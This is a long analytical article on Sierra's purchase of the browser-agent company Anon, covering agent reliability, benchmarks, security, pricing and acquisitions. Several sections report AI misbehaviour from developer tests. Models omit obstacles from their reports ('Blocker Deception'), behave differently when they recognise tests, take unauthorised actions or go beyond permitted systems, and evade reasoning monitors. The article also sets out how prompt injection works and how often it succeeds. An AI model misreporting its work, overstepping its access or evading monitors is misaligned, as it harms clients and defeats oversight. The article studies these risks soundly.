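| When a page changes | Keeps working | Often breaks until someone repairs it | Often adapts, but may make a mistake |
| Limits on access | The insurer can allow only certain actions | The account's full rights, but only the steps in the script | The account's full rights, and a free choice of steps |

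A capable model may do a job about equally well through an API or a screen. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), the same model used each method in four competitions. Its scores differed by less than four points out of about 100, and it scored higher with the screen in two of the four. Speed, cost and control are therefore stronger reasons than performance to choose an API. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends an API wherever it offers suitable operations and permissions, with the screen as a fallback.

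The browser agent's biggest disadvantage is that it's harder to control. A script has the office manager's full rights on the portal but opens the page with the clinic's bank details only if a programmer wrote that step, whereas a browser agent might open it without being instructed to. The clinic can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate account with fewer rights, if the insurer offers one. The harness can also set limits. Silna locks each browser to a single insurer's portal and each session to a single healthcare provider's data. This keeps the agent off other websites and out of other clinics' records, but the agent can still press the wrong button within the portal.

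## How far can browser agents be trusted with real accounts?

A clinic that hands its prior authorisation requests to an agent needs to know how often the agent will make mistakes and how much harm they will do. In the acquisition post, Mason claimed that reliability is the hardest problem in browser use and that the best browser agents "now outperform people on many real-world tasks". The first claim is easy to believe, mostly because of arithmetic. The second is true on at least one well-known test, but that test has little in common with the work Sierra wants Anon's technology to do.

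### Why long tasks fail

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of finishing is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every step. Over 50 steps, which is a realistic length for a prior authorisation, it comes to about 61%. Other lengths and error rates give very different results:

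| Steps in the task | 99% of steps right | 99.9% of steps right | 99.99% of steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% | 95% |

If the hours-long jobs that Mason describes take several hundred steps, even one mistake in a thousand would spoil a large share of them.

Error rates for single steps are hard to find, but ScreenSpot-Pro gives a clue. It tests whether a model can find the right place to click in a screenshot of professional software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model, reports a score of 92.7%, up from 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that missed 7% of its clicks would almost never complete a 50-step form, but the error rate on an ordinary web form should be much lower because the test uses small targets on crowded screens.

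A harness can make an agent more likely to finish a task by catching its mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, a 1% per-step error rate becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 95%. Without the harness, the model would have to make a tenth as many errors to do as well. So it's reasonable for Mason to credit better harnesses as well as better models for the recent progress.

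Real steps aren't independent, which can help or hurt. An agent that never errs on half of its portals and gets 98% of steps right on the other half still averages 99%, but it finishes 68% of its 50-step tasks instead of 61%, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks. But an agent that has opened the wrong patient's record may well misread the page the same way when the harness prompts it to check. Repairing nine errors in ten is therefore plausible for mistakes that the portal flags, such as a date in the wrong format, but optimistic for mistakes that look right.

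### Succeeding every time

A business will run the same task thousands of times, so it cares about an agent's consistency as well as its average success rate. Sierra's researchers proposed a way to measure consistency in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to exchange an order. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's written rules, and uses APIs to look up and change records. Software then compares the final database with the correct result, so an agent gets no credit for merely telling the customer that the exchange is done.

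Their measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). Programmers more often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits work in which somebody can throw away the bad attempts, but not loan applications, because the bank receives the bad ones too.

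Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, evaluates its agents in this way. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, four runs can form six pairs, and if one run failed, three pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 50%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

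Pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task eight times in a row, can separate agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent fails one in ten attempts at every task, while another always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second 90%. A clinic would much prefer the second agent, because it could learn which portals the agent can't handle and leave those to its staff.

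In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed less than half of the tasks, and that pass^8 was below 25% in the retail part. Those results are now dated, but researchers have kept extending the benchmark. The original had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, added telecoms support, in which the customer also has tools and the agent may have to guide the customer in using them, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. Another extension, τ-trait, varies the customers' behaviour and adds remote healthcare.

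The benchmark also has faults that matter more as agents improve. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version published in October, reports that some of the original tasks are impossible or have no single right answer, even after revisions, and that the way the benchmark combines scores makes some models look better than they are. If one task in twenty is broken, a 95% score may be as good as perfect, and small differences between leading agents mean very little. OpenAI left τ-bench out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra.

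τ-bench is still useful for studying consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends it for this purpose because errors can build up over a long conversation, and because its failures resemble real ones, such as breaking a company's policy or misunderstanding what the customer wants. But its agents work through APIs. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent could get through an insurer's portal.

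### Do the best agents outperform people?

The best support for Mason's claim comes from OSWorld-Verified. According to gentic.news, its 369 tasks on an Ubuntu Linux computer cover files, spreadsheets, creative programs and system settings, and the human score is 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists an agent from Intelligence-Indeed first with 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without the accessibility tree or the option of writing code to do the task. Both results are well above the human score.

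The human score in that comparison, however, comes from computer science students who attempted the first version of OSWorld in 2024, using programs that were new to them. The benchmark's maintainers fixed more than 300 bugs in July 2025, so the students may have failed some tasks because the tasks were faulty. A clerk who files twenty requests a day on the same portal should do much better there than a student seeing it for the first time.

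Fable 5's score also comes from a single run, so nobody can calculate pass^k from it. The 369 tasks are too few to measure rare errors. Even if an agent completed all of them, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on similar tasks was below about 0.8%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Anon's production records would be large enough to test this if Sierra published them, including the failures.

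Results differ a good deal on longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes for each task in OSWorld 2.0, a newer and harder benchmark, and earned a partial score of 72.6%, which includes credit for the parts of a task that an agent gets right. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists both partial scores and full completion rates for two other agents. Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Sai, an agent from Simular, had a partial score of 73.0% and fully completed 28.25%.

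The stricter score is much more relevant to a portal, because the insurer will reject a request with the wrong document attached even if the agent found the patient and filled in four pages. Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 for each one it fully completed. At $20 an hour, $56 would pay for nearly three hours of an employee's time, though some of Sai's unfinished work would presumably have saved the employee effort.

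These scores are difficult to compare. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1's run, and used another of its own models as the grader. Simular helped create the benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset that works without internet access, with simulated delays. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 only 46.7%, but with a limit of 150 steps, while Fable 5.1 was allowed 500. Yutori noted in September that the official leaderboard had not changed since June. Progress is still clear, because GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about seven points on the same subset and took roughly half the time.

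These results show that agents which beat the human score on short tasks still get something wrong in most long ones. Forty-minute tasks with many parts are hard for people too, and OpenAI published no human score for OSWorld 2.0 with them, so it's unclear whether people would do better.

Progress continued in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the new model's score would be about 64.5%. Anthropic also released a new model that month, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists better vision among the improvements. Any judgement based on the September scores may soon be too pessimistic.

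In some jobs, speed is a better argument for agents than accuracy. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed", as Fortune (2026) reported. With an updated harness, it completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. OpenAI gave no success rate for that test and no times for people doing the same tasks. Even an agent no faster than a clerk can be useful, though, because a clinic can run several at once and leave them working overnight.

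None of this tests an agent on a real customer's account. A mistake in OSWorld happens on a virtual machine that the testers can reset, and tasks in the offline subset can't involve signing in to a live website. No real patient's records can leak, and no insurer can receive the wrong form. Mason's claim holds for short computer tasks when agents are compared with people new to the software, but he didn't compare agents with the people who currently handle loans and prior authorisations.

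Production agents may do better than these benchmarks suggest, because a company can choose a narrow job and prepare for it. Silna's staff, for example, write instructions for every portal, while benchmark tasks are usually unfamiliar to the agent. A researcher could test this by giving the same few thousand requests to a clinic's staff and to an agent, then counting the wrong submissions as well as the unfinished ones. Neither Sierra nor Anon has published such a comparison.

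### When the agent leaves out the problem

An agent that can't finish a task should tell someone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

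On a portal, this could turn a small fault into a serious one. Suppose the doctor's notes for a knee scan request fail to upload. The agent submits the request without them and reports that it has been filed. The report is accurate but omits the failed upload, and the portal has produced a real confirmation number. The clinic learns about the missing notes when the insurer turns the request down, perhaps two weeks later. If the agent had mentioned the failed upload, someone could have attached the notes in a minute.

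OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company using the models outside Codex would have to write and test its own instructions. It could also make the harness rely less on the agent's report, for example by counting the attachments on the confirmation page, but such checks only catch problems that somebody has anticipated.

How an agent fails can matter more than how often it fails. Suppose one agent completes 90 out of 100 requests and passes the other ten to a person with an explanation. Another completes 98 correctly, gets two wrong and reports that all 100 went well. The second has the better success rate, but the clinic would have to check all 100 requests to find the two errors, whereas it would only have to finish the ten that the first agent passed on.

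OpenAI had earlier reported progress on a related kind of honesty. In an internal test, GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in any such test, a model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time for such reasons, and takes the new models' similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. That may be too pessimistic about routine office work, where the agent has little to gain from hiding anything, but it's still a good reason for a business to check its agents' real submissions instead of relying on the developer's scores.

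### Instructions hidden in the page

The mistakes described so far were accidents, but people also try to trick browser agents into making mistakes. *Prompt injection* means placing text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a model receives its task and the contents of the page as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction.

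The attack is *direct* if it comes from the person talking to the agent and *indirect* if it comes from something the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. Sierra's agents could face both, because they take calls from the public and, with Anon's technology, would also read other companies' websites. An insurer writes most of the pages on its own portal, so an attacker has fewer places to plant text there than on a public site. But portals also carry messages and uploaded files, which strangers may have written.

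A successful attack on a signed-in agent can do a lot of damage, because the agent can see private data and may be able to send it elsewhere. Cross (2026) recounts in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* how EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, showed that an indirect attack could extract data without the user doing anything.

Models have become much better at resisting these attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to train its models and then to test them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, and 99.99% of direct ones. About one indirect attack in 480 succeeded, compared with one in 27 against the earlier model. Results for GPT-5.6 in August had shown the same weakness to attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's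 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The risk depends heavily on the model. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks. If the two tests are comparable, attacks succeeded nearly fourteen times as often against Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. But Sol is cheaper, which gives a business with millions of tasks a strong reason to choose it. Rojas lists the newer Sol 6.2 at a quarter of the price of Astra 6.2 for the same amount of text.

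These rates mean something different from rates of accidental error, because an attacker can keep trying and reuse whatever works. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 tries. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it would take about 24.

Attempts are again only approximately independent, as Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses the results, which covered several types of agent. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6%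 by the eighth. Attacks evidently almost always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others.

Opus 4.6 is several versions old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates come from different attacks, so they can't show whose models are safer. Both sets of results do show that the chance of success on one attempt is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

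### Too much access, and the wrong form filled in correctly

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by using access its task doesn't require. OpenAI tested this with computer tasks it chose because they tended to provoke misbehaviour, such as unauthorised transactions, deleted data and attempts to get round controls. GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of them. The rate was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

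OpenAI picked difficult cases, so these aren't the rates to expect in everyday work. OpenAI also designed the test and came first in it. The differences between models are still informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model until September 2026, caused about nine times as many bad outcomes as its replacement.

Agents seem particularly likely to overstep when they are stuck. In another OpenAI test, models had to attack a practice computer system, and the task was very hard or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted system 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent doing office work could overstep in milder ways that the office manager who gave it her login didn't intend. If it can't find a patient under the clinic's account, it might look for another account it can reach, or change a setting to make an error message disappear.

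OpenAI revised its system card six days after publication to add that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That caution applies especially to a portal, where the agent can use someone's full account.

Some harmful actions break no rules. For example, an agent might request a scan of the left knee instead of the right. The patient is real, the code is valid and the clinic is entitled to make the request, so the portal accepts it. The agent receives a confirmation page and reports success. Better resistance to prompt injection or narrower permissions would not have prevented the error, because requesting scans is part of the agent's job.

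The only way to catch such an error is to compare the submission with the original record. A second model can do this, but it should work from the doctor's notes rather than the first agent's summary, which may already contain the mistake. Even then, both models may misread an ambiguous note in the same way. Ordinary software is better for anything it can match exactly, such as a date of birth or a member number.

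### What protection costs

Limiting the agent's permissions is the most dependable defence, because it works even if an attacker manipulates the model. A read-only account prevents an agent from submitting false claims, but also legitimate ones, so the clinic has to decide which tasks justify wider access. Someone also has to set up and maintain the restricted accounts, which the portals may not offer. This is harder for jobs that need access to several systems, such as originating a loan.

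Human approval can stop both attacks and honest mistakes, but it requires some of the labour that the agent was meant to save. If a clinic files 200 requests a week and a person spends two minutes checking each, the checks take nearly seven hours. If only one request in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer may start approving them without reading. Showing the reviewer the doctor's notes next to the completed form helps, but asking for approval only on the few steps that are difficult to undo helps more.

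Software can do part of the reviewing. OpenAI's Auto-review checks an agent's proposed actions and can refuse them. In the test of computer tasks, it cut bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate with Auto-review was still higher than Astra's without it, so switching to a better model may improve safety more than adding another check, though a company can do both.

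OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, which companies would normally use to build their own products, the task stops. An agent filling out a form for a clinic overnight could stop halfway through, and the staff might not find out until morning.

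Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less effective. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. Logs of what the agent did are more valuable than logs of its reasoning, because a recording of the clicks and the final page doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. But the recordings contain patients' private data, so the clinic has to store them securely and control who can watch them. Somebody also has to review them to find a mistake, and by then it has already happened.

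The case for using an agent is strongest where a mistake is easy to find and correct, such as when looking up a patient's dental cover. An agent can also prepare a prior authorisation request, and file it once the harness has compared the form with the doctor's notes. But there is almost nothing to gain from giving an agent access to the page for changing the clinic's bank details, because a person can make that change in a few minutes and it comes up perhaps once in several years.

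## Why did Sierra want Anon?

Mason's main business reason for the deal is Horizon, a platform Sierra launched on 16 July 2026. Horizon agents work towards a goal over days, weeks or months, whereas Sierra's earlier agents mostly dealt with one conversation at a time. Some of those goals, such as originating a loan, require work in systems without an API, and Mason wrote that Anon would help Sierra's agents "bridge that gap".

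### What Horizon agents do

The main example in Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* is a US healthcare provider that is helping to develop the platform. When a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist, arranging the appointment can take dozens of calls and texts with the patient, the specialist and the referring doctor.

The agent needs information from earlier calls, so that on Thursday it can use what the patient said on Monday. Horizon therefore adds two features to Sierra's older software. A *context engine* combines all the information the business and its agents have about the patient, and the agent plans its next step between contacts. If the patient has missed two morning calls, for example, it might text her in the evening instead. The business can require a person to approve particular steps.

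Sierra's August 2026 post *Rent the intelligence, own the relationship* explains the context engine in more detail. The engine combines the business's existing records, such as bills, claims and appointments, with what agents learn in conversation, and it learns which facts matter for which decisions. It treats every decision as an experiment. Usually the agent does what has worked best for similar customers, but in a small share of cases it tries a promising alternative, and the results shape later decisions. In one of Sierra's examples, customers with large unspent loyalty balances keep turning down discounts and leaving, so the agent learns to get them interested in the service again before it offers a lower price.

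Sierra hasn't published figures for how much this improves results. The method should work best when the outcome is known quickly and a failed experiment does little harm, as with a discount offer. A mortgage takes weeks to succeed or fail, so the agent would learn more slowly. An insurer's form is a bad place to experiment at all, because a failure may get a patient's request rejected.

### Where the work stops

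The referral example doesn't obviously need Anon. For this job, Sierra's product page, *Horizon*, lists only phone calls, text messages and the electronic health record. The record is the healthcare provider's own system, so the provider can give the agent access.

Booking the visit gets difficult if the patient's insurer has to approve it first. The agent may have the diagnosis and an open appointment, but the request has to go through the insurer's portal, and the insurer may have no contract with Sierra. The same problem can come up several times with a mortgage, for instance when the lender needs proof of home insurance from one company and property records from a local authority.

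Before it bought Anon, Sierra could already work around some missing APIs by having its agents phone instead. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Taylor said that Sierra's customers include both health insurers and healthcare providers, and that its agents had ended up doing business with other agents in English over ordinary phone lines. By mid-August, according to the list of posts on Sierra's site, the company had also taught its agents to get through difficult automated phone menus. A call can work well for checking the status of a claim, but it's a poor way to send ten pages of doctor's notes, and some organisations may accept a request only through their portal.

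In the same interview, Taylor said that agents that click through screens made for people were useful, because a business could get value from an old system without waiting for someone to modernise it. But he didn't think they were the long-term future. He expected software companies to offer agents their own tools and instructions, which would let them do more and do it more accurately. Eight months later, Sierra announced that it was buying Anon, which specialised in using screens. The two positions are compatible if Sierra wants Anon to finish today's cases until better connections exist. In October, Sierra and Meta also announced a standard for how consumers' own agents deal with businesses.

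### Who pays for an unfinished case?

Sierra mostly charges for results, so an agent that makes fifteen calls about a loan and then gets stuck at a portal may cost Sierra money without earning any.

Sierra's pricing rules for customer service are fairly clear. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, from December 2024, promises no charge "in most cases" if the agent fails to resolve the conversation or passes it to a person. Taylor said on Cheeky Pint that Sierra charges a pre-negotiated price for each case the agent resolves alone, nothing for a case passed to a person, and a commission on sales. Sierra charges by the conversation for some simpler work, such as greeting and routing callers. With Horizon, it also pays for however many tokens the agent needs.

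Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of clinics sends Sierra 1,000 prior authorisation requests and pays $50 for each one completed. Sierra's agents can finish 700 through APIs and phone calls, but the other 300 need a step in a portal. If unfinished cases earn nothing, Sierra loses $15,000 in fees. It then adds a browser agent that costs $2 per attempt and completes 80% of the 300. The attempts cost $600 and the 240 completed cases bring in $12,000, so Sierra is $11,400 better off. The browser agent would break even at 12 completed cases.

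This depends on what Sierra earns when one of the clinics' own employees does the portal step and the request still goes through. Sierra hasn't published its terms for that situation under Horizon. Its December 2024 post says only that the two sides agree in advance on what counts as an outcome. The answer makes a big difference to the example:

| Sierra's fee if a clinic employee does the portal step | Fees from the 300 cases without a browser agent | Fees with one, minus $600 | Sierra's gain |
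|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| $25 | $7,500 | $12,900 | $5,400 |
| $50 | $15,000 | $14,400 | −$600 |

If Sierra earned the full fee with or without the browser agent, the agent would save the clinics 240 portal steps and cost Sierra $600. Sierra would then have a reason to buy Anon only if clients demanded the feature or would pay more for it.

In *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, Morgan raises a similar question about an agent that completes 90% of a task before handing it over. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing*, published in June 2026, concedes that pricing by outcome works only when the software acts largely on its own and clearly deserves credit for the result. Otherwise, it says, the two sides argue endlessly. When a clinic's employee has to do the portal step, Sierra's software is acting less on its own and has a weaker claim to the credit.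 A browser agent would therefore help Sierra finish more cases and make it easier to charge for them.

Sierra could also hire its own clerks. At $20 an hour and 15 minutes per case, they would complete all 300 for $1,500, leaving $13,500, which is more than the browser agent alone would leave. Using the agent first and clerks for the 60 cases it failed would leave $14,100, only $600 more than using clerks for everything. If each case took a clerk an hour, the difference would be $4,200. Most of the money in the example comes from finishing the cases, regardless of the method. However, clerks are harder to add quickly, and Sierra would have to train them and give them access to patients' records.

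Mistakes could cancel much of the gain. If five of the 240 completed requests were wrong and each cost Sierra $500 to fix, its $11,400 would shrink to $8,900. One serious mistake on a loan could cost more than that.

The $50 fee matters too, since Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* estimates that Sierra charges only about $1.50 for a resolved customer service case. At that price, a $2 portal attempt would lose money even if it always succeeded. Browser agents can cost much less than $2 (one downloaded laboratory reports for 19 cents each), but long tasks cost far more. Anon's technology therefore makes much better sense for loans and prior authorisations than for the support calls on which Sierra built its business, which probably explains why Sierra bought Anon only after launching Horizon.

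### What Plaid already covered

Three months before the Anon deal, Sierra filled one gap with a direct connection by partnering with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Anon's founders had modeled their company on Plaid.

Sierra gives the example of a borrower whose credit score is slightly too low for a loan. The agent can ask to see her bank account, look at her income and spending, and continue with the application if she seems able to afford the loan. She can also make payments during the conversation. To connect the account, she picks her bank from a list, signs in, chooses which accounts to share and consents, as Sacra describes. The app then receives a token, so Sierra's agent doesn't need her password.

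More than 12,000 financial institutions connect through Plaid, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts*, so Sierra has little reason to send an agent through a bank's login page for bank data. But Plaid can't file a prior authorisation, and a mortgage needs documents from organisations that aren't banks. Plaid also helps mainly with the borrower's own accounts, so if the lender's employees have to enter the application in another company's system, the agent still needs an API or a browser for that step.

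Even this connection depends on the banks' terms. Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025) reports that Plaid agreed to pay the largest US bank for access to its customers' data. The two companies didn't disclose the amount.

PYMNTS also points out that consent becomes harder to trace when an agent arranges the connection during a conversation. It may be unclear who authorised the access, what the agent can see and who is responsible if something goes wrong. In a survey by PYMNTS and the identity company Trulioo, 63.2% of firms reported threats from agents in loan applications. Plaid at least asks the customer for explicit permission and limits access to the accounts she picks. A browser agent using her full login would have much wider access.

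### The other companies Sierra bought

Anon was at least the fourth acquisition Sierra announced in 2026. The first, in March, was Opera Tech, a Tokyo startup that sold AI to large companies. In April, *Sierra acquires Fragment in France* (Taylor and Bavor, 2026) announced the purchase of Fragment, a Paris company that helps businesses expand their operations using AI. Fragment's two founders, Olivier Moindrot and Guillaume Genthial, joined Sierra's engineers. According to Customer Service Manager's *Sierra Strengthens AI Agent Roadmap with Fragment Acquisition*, Taylor and Bavor stressed how early European businesses had adopted AI. These two deals probably had as much to do with hiring and selling in Japan and Europe as with technology.

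Sierra bought Receptive AI, which made voice agents, in March 2025. The deal brought it two founders and voice technology that it had already built into its product by the time it announced the purchase. Customer Service Manager also dates this purchase a year too late, to March 2026. Sierra's list of posts gives 26 March 2025, and the announcement describes voice as a channel available only since October, which fits 2025.

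The closest comparison with Anon is Takeoff, which Sierra bought in July 2026. Takeoff had only three people and was 14 months old, but its yearly revenue had grown from nothing in January to nearly $10 million. Its software kept an agent working on one case for days or weeks and kept track of what had happened. Customers in five industries, including lending and healthcare, used it.

Several reports tie Takeoff to the launch of Horizon. *Sierra Buys Takeoff, Launches Horizon Agent Platform* (Nicastro, 2026) called Horizon a joint platform. But Sierra had announced Horizon a week before the deal, without mentioning Takeoff. Takeoff's chief executive, Aakash Thumaty, wrote on Sierra's site that the two teams were building Horizon together, and that he had first met with Taylor and Bavor only a few weeks earlier. Sierra had probably designed much of the platform by then, and Takeoff's team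 joined to develop it further.

Takeoff's agents could apparently use portals already, which makes the purchase of Anon harder to explain. CXM's *Sierra Acquires Long-Horizon Agent Startup Takeoff* lists portals among the channels the agents worked in, along with phone calls, texts, emails and APIs. Thumaty's post doesn't explain what the agents did in the portals. With three people serving several industries, Takeoff may have built connections only to the portals its customers used, and perhaps only with accounts those customers set up for it.

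Anon had spent more than two years working on how to sign in to many different websites. Fifteen weeks after Sierra announced the Takeoff deal, Mason was still describing services without APIs as a gap. He had an obvious interest in making Anon sound necessary, but Sierra published this on its own site, and probably wouldn't have if Takeoff had already solved the problem. Most likely, Takeoff's software decides what a case needs next, and Anon's gets the agent into the website where that step has to happen.

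### Could Sierra have built or rented this?

Sierra could have relied on general AI models to use computers. In October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described an agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser that could navigate web pages for the user, and the leading models have improved a lot since. Sierra's agents already run on a mix of models, and Sierra switches to better ones as they appear, so its agents can get better at clicking and reading without an acquisition.

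However, a model still needs a clinic's login, and somebody has to manage credentials, codes and sessions and make sure each form is submitted only once. Better models make this work somewhat easier but don't remove it. They are more likely to make obsolete the parts of Anon's harness that help a weak model understand a page, since a stronger model may not need that help.

It would have been faster for Sierra to rent Browserbase's browsers or become an ordinary customer of Anon. But an outside company would then have handled live sessions in the accounts of banks' and insurers' customers, and Sierra's clients might have wanted to vet that company too. Sierra would also have paid the supplier's margin on every attempt out of a fixed fee. Renting would, however, have let Sierra cancel if insurers began offering good APIs, which it can't do with an acquisition.

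Sierra could also have built the technology itself. Silna did so for prior authorisations, with far fewer resources. Tasklet's agent uses a real browser when a website has no API, according to Y Combinator, which invested in the company. Sierra had plenty of money and had just built its own technology for navigating phone menus. It could even have started with Anon's Login Machine, which is open source.

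Experience was the main thing Sierra couldn't build quickly. A team learns the quirks of each portal mostly by failing on the real website. By Mason's count, Anon had completed hundreds of thousands of tasks. Starting from nothing might have taken Sierra a year, while its rivals were moving towards the same kind of pricing.

Decagon, which also sells customer service agents, charges for each resolved case too, so it has the same reason to complete actions in a client's systems. Salesforce first charged by the conversation for Agentforce, its agent product, then moved to credits for each action the agent takes. It has since introduced Help Agent and charges for it only when the agent resolves the problem without a person. Morgan says Intercom and Zendesk have versions of outcome pricing, and CXM lists Oracle and Adobe among companies with similar offers.

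Outcome pricing is therefore no longer unusual, though Morgan suggests that Sierra may still stand out for making it central to a wider argument that AI companies should be paid when the work gets done. When several companies charge only for finished work, the one whose agents finish more of it can charge less per case or keep a larger profit. A price per resolution doesn't show whether Decagon's or Salesforce's agents can work in another organisation's portal. Either company could rent browsers and use the same general models, so Anon is more likely to give Sierra a head start than a lasting advantage.

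### Did Sierra want the people or the technology?

Much of the evidence fits a deal made mainly to hire people. Mason put his team's expertise before the technology, and he promised only "access" to the technology. Sierra had brought in the founders of Receptive and Fragment in the same way. The photograph shows three people from Anon, while startups.gallery, a startup directory, lists Anon's staff as 11 to 50. If both are right, Sierra may have taken on a few engineers but not the rest of the company. Neither company has promised to keep Anon's product running for existing customers, which would be a strange omission if Sierra had bought Anon for its business.

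The pace of AI progress also makes Anon's engineers more valuable than its code. Code written to help a 2025 model find the right button may be useless by 2027, but the engineers will still know what goes wrong when an agent has to sign in to a bank's website. Thumaty argued that a mediocre product with an excellent team to install it beats a great product without one. He was promoting his own company, but Anon's team had the kind of experience he meant, having built and deployed agents for large banks and healthcare companies.

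Anon's technology closely fitted a specific gap in Horizon. Some of Anon's largest customers already used Sierra, so both companies had presumably passed the same clients' security reviews. That would make Anon's credential-handling system more valuable to Sierra than a few engineers who could write a new one, because banks can take months to approve software that touches their customers' accounts. Anon was also running agents in production, and Sierra could learn from their logs if Anon's contracts allowed it.

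Sierra probably wanted Anon mainly for its people. Sierra could have rented most of what Anon's software does, and Taylor doesn't expect agents to keep using screens designed for people forever, so he had little reason to pay a high price for software that only lets them do so. The credential system is the most likely exception. It took Anon years to develop, it handles the most sensitive part of the job, and Sierra will need something like it for as long as its agents have to sign in to other organisations' websites.

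## Can websites refuse such agents, and will direct connections replace them?

US courts haven't settled whether an AI agent may use a website with the account holder's permission if the site's owner objects. For example, an office manager might let an agent into her clinic's account on an insurer's portal. She is entitled to use the account, but the insurer owns the portal and may not want agents there. Courts have mostly considered the question in disputes over social networks and online shopping. The most important current case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user.

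### Why websites object

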